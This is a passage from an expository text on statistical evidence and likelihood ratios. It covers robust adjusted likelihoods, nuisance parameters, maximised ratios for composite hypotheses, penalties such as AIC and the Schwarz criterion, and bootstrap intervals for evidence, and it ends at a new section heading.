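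Intervals based on robust standard errors alone did about as well in these simulations. Shao and Guo prefer the adjusted likelihood because of their analysis of data from a trial of an injectable drug to prevent HIV, in which 4 women in the injection group and 36 in the comparison group became infected. When they deleted infections from the injection group one at a time, the upper limit of the standard robust interval for the relative infection rate fell at first, then rose once fewer than three infections were left. At that point, fewer infections among women who received the drug counted as weaker evidence that it worked. With the adjusted likelihood, the upper limit keeps falling as infections are deleted.

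### Data from families

Correlation between observations can be a worse problem than extra variation. In one of Reid's examples, an analyst treats 100 measurements as independent when each pair has a correlation of 0.1. The variance of their mean is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times what the analyst thinks, so the true standard error is 3.3 times the analyst's. In a study made up of many such groups, a/b for the mean would be 1/10.9, or 0.092. The peak of M′ would be 0.27 for k = 8, and the adjustment would reduce an apparent ratio of 32 to 1.4.

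The adjustment handles correlation within groups if the analyst estimates b by adding up the slopes in each group and then squaring each total. Squaring each person's slope separately ignores the correlation and can give an estimated a/b close to 1, which makes the adjustment look unnecessary. Summing by group requires many independent groups. A single group of 100 people provides only one independent sum of slopes, which is too little to estimate b usefully this way.

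Baskurt and Strug tested the method on simulated families of 12, in which each copy of a genetic variant multiplied the odds of a disease by 5.8, a logistic regression coefficient of 1.76. Relatives' disease outcomes were correlated, but the working model was an ordinary logistic regression that treated everybody as independent. Over 10,000 simulated data sets, the average estimate was 1.798 with 30 families and 1.762 with 500, so the working model still estimated the right coefficient. After the adjustment, the probability of misleading evidence for k = 8 came closer to the bump function, which peaks at 0.021, as the number of families grew.

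They also tried a more elaborate working model, which multiplies the likelihoods of all pairs of relatives and includes a parameter for their dependence. It worked well for families consisting only of siblings. For families with two parents and three children, its estimates approached 1.899 even with 1,000 families, although the true coefficient was 2. The simpler model, which ignored the correlation, reached 2.002. A more realistic model can therefore be a worse choice here, because the adjustment can correct a likelihood that overstates the information in the data, but not one whose estimates approach the wrong value.

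The analysis of real data tested whether any of 2,087 genetic variants was associated with reading disorder in 137 families with a form of epilepsy and 1,000 unrelated people. Most participants were unrelated, and a/b was 0.88 for the leading variant. That variant's adjusted likelihood ratio for an odds ratio of about 2 over no association was almost 24,000, compared with about 95,000 without the adjustment.

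### Small samples and distant rivals

The theory describes large samples. In small ones, the normal approximation or the estimate of a/b may be poor.

The approximation can be good even in a small sample. Suppose an investigator has ten weekly counts from a negative binomial distribution with mean 1 and variance 2, and knows that a/b is 0.5. For k = 8, the adjustment lowers the exact probability of misleading evidence from 0.061 to 0.021 for the worst rival above the true mean, and from 0.090 to 0.019 for the worst rival below it. The approximation gives 0.075 before the adjustment and 0.021 after it for both rivals.

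In practice nobody knows a/b, so it has to be estimated. If the ward's 30 weekly counts are negative binomial, the estimated ratio of variance to mean has a standard error of about 0.6 around the true value of 2. An error of that size in either direction would change the ward's adjusted ratio from 5.7 to about 4 or about 11, and 11 would count as strong evidence at k = 8. In a very short series the counts might all be equal, which would make the estimate of b zero and the power infinite.

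The errors also tend to go in one direction. Noma, Sunada and Gosho warn in *Quasi-likelihood ratio tests and the Bartlett-type correction for improved inferences* that methods based on the sandwich variance can seriously understate the uncertainty in small and moderate samples. If the estimate of b is too small, the power is too large and the adjusted ratio is stronger than it should be. Their remedy is to simulate the likelihood ratio statistic many times and rescale it by its simulated average. This works well in their setting, a Poisson model for yes-or-no outcomes, because the true distribution of such an outcome is known once its probability is. An analyst of erratic counts can't simulate them this way, because their true distribution is unknown.

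Very high thresholds require an accurate approximation far into the tail. Baskurt and Strug tested the adjusted ratio by simulating their epilepsy study with no true association and k = 1,000. For a rival odds ratio of 2, they put the upper limit on the probability of any misleading result at 0.325, counting the variants as 1,413 independent tests. That is 0.00023 per test, more than twice the bump function's maximum of 0.0001. When they enlarged the simulated sample from 1,444 people to 1,888, the figure per test fell to 0.00013, which is much closer to the maximum but still above it.

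Distance matters because a and b describe the likelihood only near the target. In Noma and colleagues' setting, suppose 60 of 100 patients recover, and we compare recovery probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The Poisson model gives a ratio of 2.6 in favour of 0.6. A yes-or-no outcome varies less than a Poisson count with the same mean, so the estimated power is above 1, at 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, and the adjusted ratio is 10.5. The correct binomial ratio is 7.5, so the adjustment overshoots and makes evidence that is weak at k = 8 under the correct model appear strong. With 5,102 recoveries among 10,000 patients, and probabilities of 0.5102 and 0.5, the two probabilities are much closer together but about the same number of standard errors apart. The adjusted ratio is then 8.2 and the correct one 8.0.

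For two values a fixed distance apart, Dennis and colleagues' formula for M′ is a better guide than the bump function, because it uses the average and standard deviation of the actual contributions. Raising the ratio to the power a/b has the same effect as raising the threshold from k to k^(b/a), so the analyst can put the higher threshold into the formula. With a power of 0.5 and k = 8, the new threshold is 64. The peak of M′ is 0.017 if the true mean is 4 and the rival is 5, and 0.025 if the true mean is 5 and the rival is 4. Both are near 0.021, the peak for a correct likelihood, so means of 4 and 5 are close enough together for the adjustment to work.

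The statistician David Freedman objected to robust standard errors in general. Breheny quotes his doubt that applied researchers should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter". A mean count escapes this objection because it meets Royall and Tsou's requirement about the target: the parameter is the right one even though the model is wrong. The objection still holds for the log-normal model that overstates a mean by 28%, and an analyst who computes a/b without checking the target will see no sign of the error. Breheny advises that fixing the model is always better than adjusting the standard errors, but that assumes the analyst can find a better model, and the pairs-of-relatives example shows that a more detailed one may miss the target.

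Even a perfect adjustment protects only as well as a correct model does, and that protection applies only when one of the two values being compared is the target. If the ward's true mean is 4.48, the values 4 and 5 are almost equally wrong by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. After 1,000 weeks of counts with a variance twice the mean, the adjusted ratio would still favour one of them by a factor of 32 or more about 74% of the time, and which one it favoured would be mostly chance. With true Poisson counts and no adjustment, this would happen about 82% of the time.

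## Models whose parameters are estimated from the data

An adjusted likelihood compares two stated values of a parameter, but scientists more often compare whole models with unknown parameters, such as two regression equations with different predictors. They usually find the parameter values that maximise each model's likelihood, then divide one maximum by the other. Both hypotheses then depend on the data, so the guarantees for hypotheses fixed in advance don't carry over to this maximised ratio.

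### Why the larger model always fits better

Suppose model 1 predicts crop yields from rainfall, and model 2 predicts them from rainfall and soil acidity. Model 1 is the special case of model 2 in which the coefficient for acidity is zero, so the two models are nested. The best fit of model 2 is therefore always at least as good as the best fit of model 1, and the maximised ratio never favours model 1, even if model 1 is true.

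Write G² for twice the logarithm of the maximised ratio in favour of the larger model. Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that if the smaller model is true, G² has a known distribution in large samples. It behaves like the sum of ν squared standard normal variables (a chi-square distribution), where ν is the number of extra parameters. A maximised ratio of 8 corresponds to a G² of 2 log 8, or 4.16. These are the probabilities of strong evidence for the larger model when the smaller one is true:

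| Extra parameters | Ratio of 8 or more | Ratio of 32 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.041 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.527 | 0.226 |
| 10 | 0.940 | 0.732 |

With one extra parameter, the probability is twice the peak of the bump function, because the estimate can fall on either side of the true value. With two, it is exactly 1/k, and with more it is higher. An analyst who adds five irrelevant predictors to a true model will find "fairly strong" evidence for them more than half the time. Collecting more data doesn't lower these probabilities, because the distribution of G² doesn't depend on the sample size.

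The 1/k bound fails here because the ratio averages more than 1, as in the example of the coin tossed twice. If model 1 fixes a normal mean at its true value and model 2 leaves it free, the maximised ratio is exp(Z²/2), where Z is a standard normal variable. This ratio has an infinite average.

### Profile likelihood

Estimating parameters does less harm when they are not the ones being compared. Someone who compares two values of a mean may also have to estimate the standard deviation, which is then called a nuisance parameter. The profile likelihood for each value of the mean is the highest likelihood that value can have with any standard deviation.

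For example, suppose ten measurements have a mean of 1, and their squared deviations from it add up to 9. For a hypothesised mean of 1, the best-fitting variance is 9/10 = 0.9. For a hypothesised mean of 0, it is 19/10 = 1.9, because the measurements lie farther from 0. The profile likelihood ratio for 1 over 0 is (1.9/0.9)^5, or about 42. If the standard deviation were known to be 1, the ratio would be about 148. The profile ratio is lower because the larger variance makes measurements far from 0 less improbable under a mean of 0.

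Royall showed in 2000 that M for profile likelihood ratios follows the bump function in large samples, provided the model is smooth and the number of parameters stays fixed. With k = 8, M for any one rival value therefore still peaks at 0.021. Misleading ratios are more common in small samples. The probability that some mean has at least 8 times the likelihood of the true one is 0.085 with five measurements and 0.050 with 20, and it approaches 0.041 as the sample grows.

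The result fails if each new observation brings its own nuisance parameter. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published the standard example in 1948. Suppose a clinic measures each patient twice to estimate the error variance of a blood-pressure monitor. Every patient has a different, unknown pressure. The best-fitting value for a patient is the average of the two readings, and the readings are usually closer to this average than to the true pressure. As the number of patients grows, the estimated error variance converges to half the true value.

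If the true variance is 1, each patient adds an average of log 2 − 1/2 = 0.193 to the log of the profile likelihood ratio for a variance of 0.5 over a variance of 1. After 100 patients, the ratio typically favours the wrong variance by about 240 million to 1, and M approaches 1.

The clinic can avoid the problem by analysing only the difference between each patient's two readings, which doesn't depend on the patient's pressure. The likelihood of these differences, called a marginal likelihood, favours the true variance over 0.5 by a typical factor of 4.6 million after 100 patients. *Likelihood Inference in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* describes marginal likelihood along with conditional likelihood, which treats some summary of the data as given, and adjustments to the profile likelihood.

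These remedies depend on the structure of the problem, and some models have no convenient summary free of the nuisance parameters. *Is profile likelihood a true likelihood?* (2018) notes that Royall and other likelihood theorists recommend profile likelihood as the most general solution but concede that it is ad hoc. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, considers nuisance parameters a significant problem for measuring evidence by likelihood. Breheny (2025), in *Likelihood theory*, points out that more data do not remove the problem, because people with more data try to fit more complex models.

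### Maximised ratios for composite hypotheses

Comparing two values of a mean with an unknown variance is already a comparison of composite hypotheses, since each mean allows many variances. Zhiwei Zhang argues in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* that anyone who accepts profile likelihood there should accept maximised ratios generally. He starts from two axioms:

- If every value in hypothesis 1 has a higher likelihood than every value in hypothesis 2, the data support hypothesis 1.
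- If the data support some hypothesis over hypothesis 2, they also support anything that hypothesis implies over hypothesis 2.

It follows that the data support whichever hypothesis contains the value with the higher likelihood. Zhang also measures the strength of the support by the maximised ratio, though he acknowledges that this does not follow from the axioms.

For the 17 patients of whom nine recovered, the ratio is 91 in favour of "θ is greater than 0.2" over "θ is at most 0.2", a comparison that Royall's theory does not cover. Zhang's other examples include a trial of 164 children with a kidney cancer, in which the response rate was 94.3% with chemotherapy and 90.8% with radiation. The ratio is 138 in favour of the hypothesis that chemotherapy's response rate is no more than ten percentage points below radiation's, but only 1.4 in favour of the hypothesis that chemotherapy's rate is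 higher.

David Bickel defends the same measure. Bickel (2012), in *The Strength of Statistical Evidence for Composite Hypotheses*, derives it from the law of likelihood and inference to the best explanation, which judges a hypothesis by the best account it can give of the data. Bickel (2014), in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm*, proves that the maximised ratio is the only measure of evidence that equals the change in odds under some prior and never gives a hypothesis more support than anything that hypothesis implies.

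Ordinary Bayesian measures can violate the second. Suppose θ must be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with equal prior probabilities. The nine recoveries multiply the odds of "θ is 0.5" by 36 but the odds of "θ is 0.2 or 0.5" by only 11, although the narrower claim implies the broader one. The maximised ratio is 22 for both claims.

Bickel reports that Jeffrey Blume, in *Likelihood and Composite Hypotheses* (2013), sees no need to assign a strength of evidence to a composite hypothesis, because the likelihoods already show which individual parameter values the data support better than others. Blume had earlier objected that there is no unique way to reduce many likelihoods to one number, since we could take the maximum, the minimum or a weighted average. Zhang replies that the minimum gives absurd results and that the average depends on a prior.

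Blume's argument about strength is the better one. Bickel's theorem allows a different prior for each hypothesis, and the prior that reproduces the maximised ratio puts all its weight on the best-fitting values, which nobody could know beforehand. Someone who expected θ to be 0.9 if it exceeded 0.2 should treat the nine recoveries as evidence against "greater than 0.2", whatever the maximised ratio is. The maximised ratio correctly compares how well the best member of each hypothesis fits. But a ratio of 8 means much less if one hypothesis had five more parameters to fit with, so the fixed benchmarks for ratios of simple hypotheses do not apply to maximised ratios.

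Zhang and Bickel both acknowledge that when the parameter can vary continuously, the data usually cannot favour a single value over the hypothesis that the parameter has some other value, because values very close to it fit almost equally well. A partial solution is to widen the single value to an interval. Bickel (2010), a preprint of the 2012 paper, reports that this substantially reduces the probability of misleading evidence even in small samples. Suppose the true mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. With 100 measurements, the probability that the ratio reaches 8 is 0.041 against "the mean is exactly 0" and 0.002 against "the mean is between −0.1 and 0.1". The data can also favour the interval hypothesis, and with 1,000 measurements the probability of strong evidence for it is 0.74. However, the investigator has to decide which differences are too small to matter.

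### Lele's evidence functions

Lele's evidence functions, which estimate which of two models is closer to the true process g, offer a different approach. Lele's requirements for them include the following:

- Exchanging the two models reverses the direction of the evidence but leaves its strength unchanged.
- The result does not depend on the units of measurement or on how the analyst writes the parameters.
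- As the sample grows, the probability of strong evidence for the closer model approaches 1, even if both models are wrong.

A conventional significance test fails the third requirement, because its Type 1 error rate stays at 5% however large the sample.

In large samples, no evidence function is more likely than the log-likelihood ratio to give strong evidence for the closer model. Dennis and colleagues describe Lele's proof of this as a combination of the classical Neyman-Pearson lemma and Fisher's classical lower limit on the variance of an estimate. By the lemma, no test of two simple hypotheses is more powerful than the likelihood ratio test with the same Type 1 error rate. Maximum likelihood reaches Fisher's limit in large samples. Both results assume that the data come from the model, so gross errors in the data can remove the log-likelihood ratio's advantage.

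Suppose an investigator compares normal means of 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody types 120 instead of 1.20. A measurement x adds x − 0.5 to the log-likelihood ratio for a mean of 1, so the mistyped value adds 119.5. If the true mean is 0, about 240 correct measurements are needed to cancel it. The investigator could instead choose the mean with the smaller total distance from the data. A single measurement then contributes at most 1 to the difference between the two totals. But if the data are normal and the two means are close together, this method needs about 57% more observations to be as reliable as the likelihood ratio.

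The Hellinger divergence is another measure that limits the effect of outliers. In one common form it is

H(g, f) = 1 − Σ √(g(x)f(x)),

which is 0 when f equals g and can never exceed 1. In the earlier example with three outcomes, model 1 was almost perfect but ruled out an outcome with a true probability of 0.001, and model 2 was badly wrong about the common outcomes. A single occurrence of the rare outcome reduces the likelihood of model 1 to zero. But if 1,000 observations match the true probabilities exactly, model 1 is much closer to the data by the Hellinger divergence, at 0.0005 compared with 0.164 for model 2.

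Estimates based on the Hellinger divergence also lose less efficiency than those from many robust methods. Rudolf Beran showed in 1977 that they are as precise as maximum likelihood estimates in large samples when the model is correct. In smaller samples they can be less precise, and for continuous measurements the analyst must first smooth the data into an estimate of g, which adds further error.

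### Two penalties for extra parameters

When parameters are estimated from the data, the ratio of maximised likelihoods is not an evidence function for nested models, because it can never favour the smaller model. The usual fix is to subtract a penalty from each model's fit for every parameter it estimates. Dennis and colleagues propose treating the resulting comparisons as evidence and checking which of them satisfy Lele's requirements.

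The best-known penalty comes from Hirotugu Akaike, who worked it out in 1971. For a model with r estimated parameters and maximised likelihood L̂, the Akaike information criterion is

AIC = −2 log L̂ + 2r.

The Schwarz criterion (SIC, also called BIC) replaces the 2 in the penalty with the logarithm of the sample size:

SIC = −2 log L̂ + r log n.

Lower values of AIC and the Schwarz criterion are better. If the larger model has ν extra parameters, its advantage is G² − 2ν by AIC and G² − ν log n by the Schwarz criterion. Under an early rule of thumb, an advantage of 2 or more was evidence for the larger model, and −2 or less was evidence for the smaller one. These cut-offs are lenient, because a difference of 2 corresponds to a penalised likelihood ratio of only 2.7, while Royall's benchmark ratio of 8 corresponds to a difference of 4.16.

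Suppose the larger model has one extra parameter and the smaller model is true. In large samples, the cut-offs of ±2 give these probabilities:

| Observations | AIC: M | AIC: W | Schwarz: M | Schwarz: W | Schwarz: strong evidence for the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.954 | 0.010 | 0.096 | 0.893 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.954 | 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.973 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.954 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.993 |

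AIC can't give strong evidence for the smaller model when the larger one has only one extra parameter. G² is never negative, so the larger model's advantage is never below −2, and it equals −2 only if the extra parameter doesn't improve the fit. With five extra parameters, the probability of strong evidence for the smaller model is 0.844, while M is 0.035 and W is 0.121. These probabilities also stay the same at every sample size. Dennis and colleagues conclude that AIC behaves like a conventional test with a fixed Type 1 error rate, except that the user usually doesn't know the rate.

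The Schwarz criterion does satisfy Lele's third requirement, but in moderate samples it often misses small effects. Suppose measurements have a standard deviation of 1, the smaller model fixes their mean at 0, and the true mean is 0.2, so that only the larger model is correct:

| Observations | AIC: strong evidence for the larger model | Schwarz: strong evidence for the larger model | Schwarz: strong evidence for the smaller model |
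|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |

With 100 observations and a true mean of 0.2, the Schwarz criterion is more likely to give strong evidence for the wrong model than for the right one. A larger sample corrects this, but the criterion then favors the wrong model at other means. With 10,000 observations and a true mean of 0.01, which is one standard error from zero, it gives strong evidence for a mean of exactly 0 about 95% of the time. As the sample grows, the peak of the bump function stays at the same height for simple hypotheses but rises towards 1 for the Schwarz criterion, although it occurs at effects that become too small to matter for most purposes.

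The editorial *Evidential Statistics, Model Identification, and Science* (2022) summarises one use of the criterion in ecology, Jerde and colleagues' study of fish metabolism. Rival theories hold that a fish's resting metabolic rate is proportional to its body mass raised to the power 0.67, 0.75 or 1. Jerde and colleagues tested these theories with 1,456 measurements from 12 species. They counted a difference above 7 as strong evidence, which corresponds to a ratio of 33, close to Royall's higher benchmark. The best estimate of the power was 0.89, and the values within the strong-evidence limit ran from 0.82 to 0.99, which excludes all three theories. The two best models differed by only 1.5, or a factor of about 2, so the data were too weak to show whether the power varies between species.

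### How fast the penalty must grow

Ryuei Nishii stated the general condition in 1988. The penalty per parameter must grow more slowly than the sample size n but faster than log log n. The criterion then eventually picks the closest model, and if several nested models are equally close, it picks the smallest.

The penalty's growth has an upper limit because G² grows in proportion to n when the larger model is closer to the truth, so a penalty that grew as fast could prevent the larger model from ever being chosen. The lower limit comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which also explains why repeated significance tests eventually reject a true hypothesis. When the smaller model is true and there is one extra parameter, G² keeps returning to values near 2 log log n as data accumulate. A penalty that grows faster than log log n eventually stays above these values. If the error probability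 only had to approach zero at a single sample size as that size increased, any penalty that grows without limit would be enough.

The Schwarz penalty of log n lies between the limits, and AIC's constant 2 is too small. AICc, the small-sample version of AIC, has the same defect because its extra penalty vanishes as n grows. The Hannan-Quinn criterion uses a penalty of about 2 log log n, close to the lower limit. With one unnecessary parameter and cut-offs of ±2, its M is 0.025 for 100 observations and still 0.011 for 10,000. Dennis and colleagues recommend this criterion to investigators who would rather include a few spurious variables than miss small real effects.

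### When both fitted models are wrong

The estimated parameters of a misspecified model converge to the values that bring the model closest to g. The distribution with those values is the model's best-fitting member. Quang Vuong showed in 1989 that the behaviour of the maximised likelihood ratio depends on whether the two models have the same best-fitting member.

The two models can share the same best approximation to the truth if they are nested or overlap. The extra parameters then don't improve the approximation, even though neither model is true. G² no longer has a chi-square distribution, but its distribution still doesn't depend on the sample size. As the sample size grows, M′ and W′ therefore stay constant for AIC and go to zero for the Schwarz criterion, as they do when the smaller model is true.

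The constants can be much worse, however. Suppose weekly falls on a hospital ward have a mean of 5 and a variance of 10. Model 1 is a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5, and model 2 allows any mean. The best-fitting distribution in both models is the Poisson with a mean of 5. Because the variance is twice what that distribution implies, G² is typically twice as large as it would be if the counts were Poisson. AIC then gives strong evidence for the unnecessary parameter with probability 0.157 instead of 0.046. The Schwarz criterion's growing penalty eventually overcomes the misspecification, but slowly. Its probability of giving strong evidence for the unnecessary parameter is 0.069 after 100 weeks and 0.018 after 10,000, compared with 0.010 and 0.001 if the counts were Poisson.

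If the two best-fitting members are different distributions, the logarithm of the maximised ratio behaves as it does for two simple hypotheses, with ΔK calculated for those two members. If one model is closer to the true distribution, the average of this logarithm grows in proportion to n, so a penalty of 2 or log n per parameter becomes negligible in large samples, and M′ and W′ go to zero for both criteria.

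Suppose the ward's analyst compares a Poisson model with a geometric one, both with unknown means, and the true counts are negative binomial. Each model has one parameter, so the penalties cancel. The Poisson model is closer to the truth, with a ΔK of 0.074. With cut-offs of ±2, M′ is about 0.24 after 100 weeks and 0.02 after 1,000. If the two best-fitting members were different but equally close to the truth, the evidence would strongly favour one model by chance in nearly every large sample, as with the fair coin and the models 0.4 and 0.6, and neither penalty would prevent this.

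The same cut-off can therefore have very different error rates in different comparisons. In *Error Statistics Using the Akaike and Bayesian Information Criteria*, Cheng and Sterner (2024) try to control these rates directly. They simulate data from the rivals of the best-scoring model to work out how large a lead a wrong model can gain by chance, and accept the winner only if its actual lead is larger. This works well if one candidate is true. In a simulation where none of the candidates was true, with normal data with a mean of 4 and candidate means of 3.8, 4.1 and 4.15, the method picked the wrong winner more than 5% of the time until the sample reached about 750. The error rates then fell to zero.

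Spanos (2010), in *Akaike-type criteria and the reliability of inference*, objects to ranking models by such criteria at all, arguing that they assume an adequate family of models without testing it. Ptolemy's model of planetary motion fits the observations closely, but its residuals show strong patterns over time, so it misses some regularities in the data. Kepler's model leaves no such patterns. The objection applies equally to AIC and the Schwarz criterion, since neither penalty shows whether the best candidate is adequate. Dennis and colleagues agree that a separate check of adequacy is needed.

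### Prediction as a different aim

Defenders of AIC can reply that Akaike wanted to find the model that would predict new data best after its parameters had been estimated from a limited sample, not the closest model. The estimates contain errors, and a model with more parameters has more of these errors.

Fitting one useless parameter raises the log-likelihood of the existing data by 1/2 on average, because the estimate adapts to chance variation in those data. For the same reason, it lowers the expected log-likelihood of a new sample of the same size by 1/2. The log-likelihood of the existing data therefore overstates how well the model will predict new data by an average of 1 per parameter, or 2 on the scale of −2 log L̂. AIC corrects for this by adding a penalty of 2 for each parameter.

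Now suppose the extra parameter's true value is c standard errors from zero. Leaving the parameter out lowers the expected log-likelihood of the new sample by c²/2, and estimating the parameter lowers that log-likelihood by 1/2. The larger model therefore predicts better only if c is greater than 1. G² averages 1 + c², so the AIC difference, G² − 2, averages c² − 1, which is twice the larger model's advantage in expected log-likelihood.

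With 100 measurements, a standard deviation of 1 and a true mean of 0.05, c is 0.5. The larger model is closer to the truth, because only it includes the true mean, but the smaller model, which fixes the mean at 0, predicts better on average.

By this standard, AIC's constant error rate is a modest fault. An analyst who picks the model with the lower AIC includes a useless parameter 16% of the time, which lowers the log-likelihood of a new sample by an average of 0.29. The Schwarz criterion's errors can reduce it more. With 10,000 observations and a parameter 2.5 standard errors from zero, the criterion picks the smaller model 70% of the time, and the loss is 3.1 each time it does. Always estimating the parameter would give an average loss of 0.5.

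Choosing a model by AIC is defensible for forecasting more data of the same kind, but many users interpret the chosen variables as causes. Suppose a regression has 1,000 observations and ten irrelevant predictors, uncorrelated with each other and with the relevant ones. The model with the lowest AIC includes at least one of the ten about 82% of the time, compared with about 8% for the model chosen by the Schwarz criterion. An ecologist forecasting next year's bird counts may lose little accuracy by including an irrelevant variable, but changing that variable would not raise the counts.

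## Judging the reliability of an observed ratio by resampling

When both models are wrong, an investigator can't calculate M′ and W′, because they depend on the unknown true process g. In *Assessing the Global and Local Uncertainty of Scientific Evidence*, Mark Taper, Subhash Lele and colleagues use the data in place of g. They use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data, to estimate how much the evidence would vary from one study to the next.

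The method is easiest to apply to two simple hypotheses. In an earlier example, a fair coin landed heads 516 times in 1,000 tosses, and the data favoured a probability of 0.6 over 0.4 by a factor of about 430,000, although both values are equally wrong. To resample, we draw 1,000 times at random from the recorded tosses, putting each one back before the next draw, and compute the likelihood ratio for the new set. Across thousands of such sets, the middle 95% of the ratios run from about 190,000 in favour of 0.4 to more than 10^16 in favour of 0.6. Since this interval includes 1, we cannot tell from the data which model is closer to the truth.

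Vuong's test gave the same answer using a large-sample formula. Taper and colleagues prefer resampling because, in their simulations, the evidence followed such formulas only when the sample was quite large.

The share of resamples that mislead is a poor estimate of M′ here. About 12% of the resamples favour 0.4 by a factor of 8 or more, but the probability of such evidence in 1,000 new tosses is about 44%. The two differ because the resamples come from data with 51.6% heads, while the real coin lands heads half the time. The interval is safer to rely on because it allows for the possibility that the first sample was lucky.

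### The algorithm for fitted models

When the models have unknown parameters, Taper and colleagues measure the evidence by the difference between the models' Schwarz criteria. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw n observations from the data with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Refit both models to this new sample.
3. Calculate the difference between their Schwarz criteria on the new sample.
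4. Repeat these steps thousands of times.
5. Smooth the results into a distribution and take its 2.5% and 97.5% points as a 95% interval. The mean of the distribution serves as the estimate of the evidence.

Both models must use the same resample each time. Two similar models tend to fit well or badly on the same resamples, so the difference between their fits varies much less than either fit does.

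This is the global version. The local version differs only in the third step, where it refits the models to the resampled data but calculates their likelihoods on the original data.

Suppose 100 measurements with a known standard deviation of 1 have a mean of 0.5. Model 1 estimates the mean and model 2 fixes it at 0. G² is 100 × 0.5² = 25, and subtracting the Schwarz penalty of log 100 = 4.6 leaves a difference of 20.4 in favour of model 1. The mean of a resample varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.1. If Z is a standard normal variable, the resampled differences are approximately

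global: (5 + Z)² − 4.6,

local: 25 − Z² − 4.6.

The global 95% interval runs from 4.6 to 43.8, and the local one from 15.4 to 20.4. The local interval is narrower because the original data stay fixed, and a refitted mean fits them only slightly worse than 0.5 does.

The global interval describes how much the evidence might differ if another team repeated the study. Its target is 2nΔK, adjusted for the penalty, where ΔK compares the best-fitting members of the two models. The local interval describes how much errors in the estimated parameters affect the evidence in these data. Its target is the evidence that the same data would give if each model had the parameter values that bring it closest to g.

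The two intervals also respond differently to more data. With 400 measurements and the same mean, the evidence rises to 94. The global interval doubles in width to about 78, while the local one is still only 5 wide. The coin example has no parameters to estimate, so its local interval has zero width. An investigator who used that interval would treat the factor of 430,000 as perfectly reliable.

Taper and colleagues use the same cut-off for strong evidence as the fish study, a difference of 7 (a ratio of 33). They call a difference between 4 and 7 "prognostic". They call evidence "secure" if the end of its interval nearest zero is beyond 4, and "very secure" if that end is beyond 7. The evidence in the example is strong, and it is secure by the global interval and very secure by the local one.

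### Fourteen arrangements of two models and the truth

Two fitted models can be nested, overlapping or separate, and the true process can lie inside one, both or neither. Taper and colleagues identified 14 such arrangements, seven with a true model and seven without. They simulated each 1,000 times, using regressions with up to three predictors and 100 observations.

In 12 of the 14 arrangements, the global 95% intervals contained their target in 94% to 100% of trials, but in the other two they did so in none. The local intervals contained their own target in 97% to 99% of trials in all 14 arrangements. They were also shorter, averaging 7 to 14 in width, compared with 8 to 49 for the global intervals.

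Both failures involve nested models whose best approximation to the truth lies in the smaller model. In one the smaller model is true, and in the other both models are wrong. ΔK is zero in both cases, so the target is just the penalty, which is 4.6 in favour of the smaller model. But the larger model fits every resample at least as well as the smaller, so the resampled evidence for the smaller model is always below 4.6. The whole interval therefore lies below the target.

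The global interval can miss its target by a tiny amount. In the example with a normal mean, suppose the true mean is 0 and the sample mean is one standard error away. The global interval for the evidence in favour of the smaller model then runs from −4.2 to 4.602, just short of the target of 4.605. A reader who used this interval would still correctly conclude that the data are inconclusive. The local interval can extend above 4.6 because parameters refitted to a resample may fit the original data worse than the smaller model does.

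The simulations with wrong models tested only slightly wrong ones. In every misspecified arrangement, the better model left out only predictors with a coefficient of 0.05, each of which accounts for about 0.25% as much variation as the random error. The simulations show that the intervals remain reliable when the omissions are small, but they do not test coverage when both models are badly wrong.

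### How often secure evidence misleads

A second set of simulations did include badly wrong models. Taper and colleagues generated data from a model of plant diversity and compared two simplified versions of it, each lacking one causal link. When both models were slightly wrong, they lacked the two weakest links. When both were badly wrong, they lacked the two strongest. These are the proportions of 1,000 data sets that gave strong evidence of each kind:

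| Comparison | Interval | Misleading, secure | Misleading, insecure | Correct, insecure | Correct, secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model true, larger difference | global | 0 | 0.001 | 0.447 | 0.375 |
| | local | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.724 |
| One model true, smaller difference | global | 0 | 0.001 | 0.371 | 0.085 |
| | local | 0.001 | 0 | 0.152 | 0.306 |
| Both slightly wrong | global | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.390 | 0.099 |
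| | local | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.126 | 0.361 |
| Both badly wrong | global | 0.003 | 0.068 | 0.400 | 0.104 |
| | local | 0.046 | 0.025 | 0.137 | 0.367 |

When both models were badly wrong, 7.1% of data sets gave strong evidence for the worse one, more than twice the 1/k bound of 3% for a ratio of 33. Nearly all of these misleading results were insecure under the global interval, but only about a third were insecure under the local interval. Of the strong results that were secure under the local interval, 11% were misleading, compared with 3% under the global interval.

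The global interval does this by being very cautious. In the same comparison, only about a fifth of the correct strong results counted as secure under it, so waiting for secure evidence would usually require a much larger sample. Taper and colleagues recommend the global interval for building up scientific knowledge. They consider the local interval better for decisions with explicit costs, provided the models are close to correct. This division is sensible, but an ecologist can seldom show that the models are close enough.

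When the models in the simulations were badly wrong, the ordinary Schwarz difference had almost no correlation with the bootstrap mean and could hardly ever identify the better model securely. In the other three comparisons, the two measures were nearly identical. An investigator who finds a large gap between them therefore has some reason to suspect that both models are poor.

Resampling does not automatically correct for choosing the hypotheses after seeing the data. The editorial in *Evidential Statistics, Model Identification, and Science* calls choosing them this way legitimate, and even beneficial, in evidential statistics, and adds that the bootstrap now gives a better understanding of the uncertainty. But in the trick deck example, every resample contains the same single card, so the ratio of 52 in favour of the trick deck never varies and appears completely reliable. To allow for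 the choice of hypotheses, the investigator would have to repeat it in every resample, and with one card even that would not help.

### Plant diversity after fire

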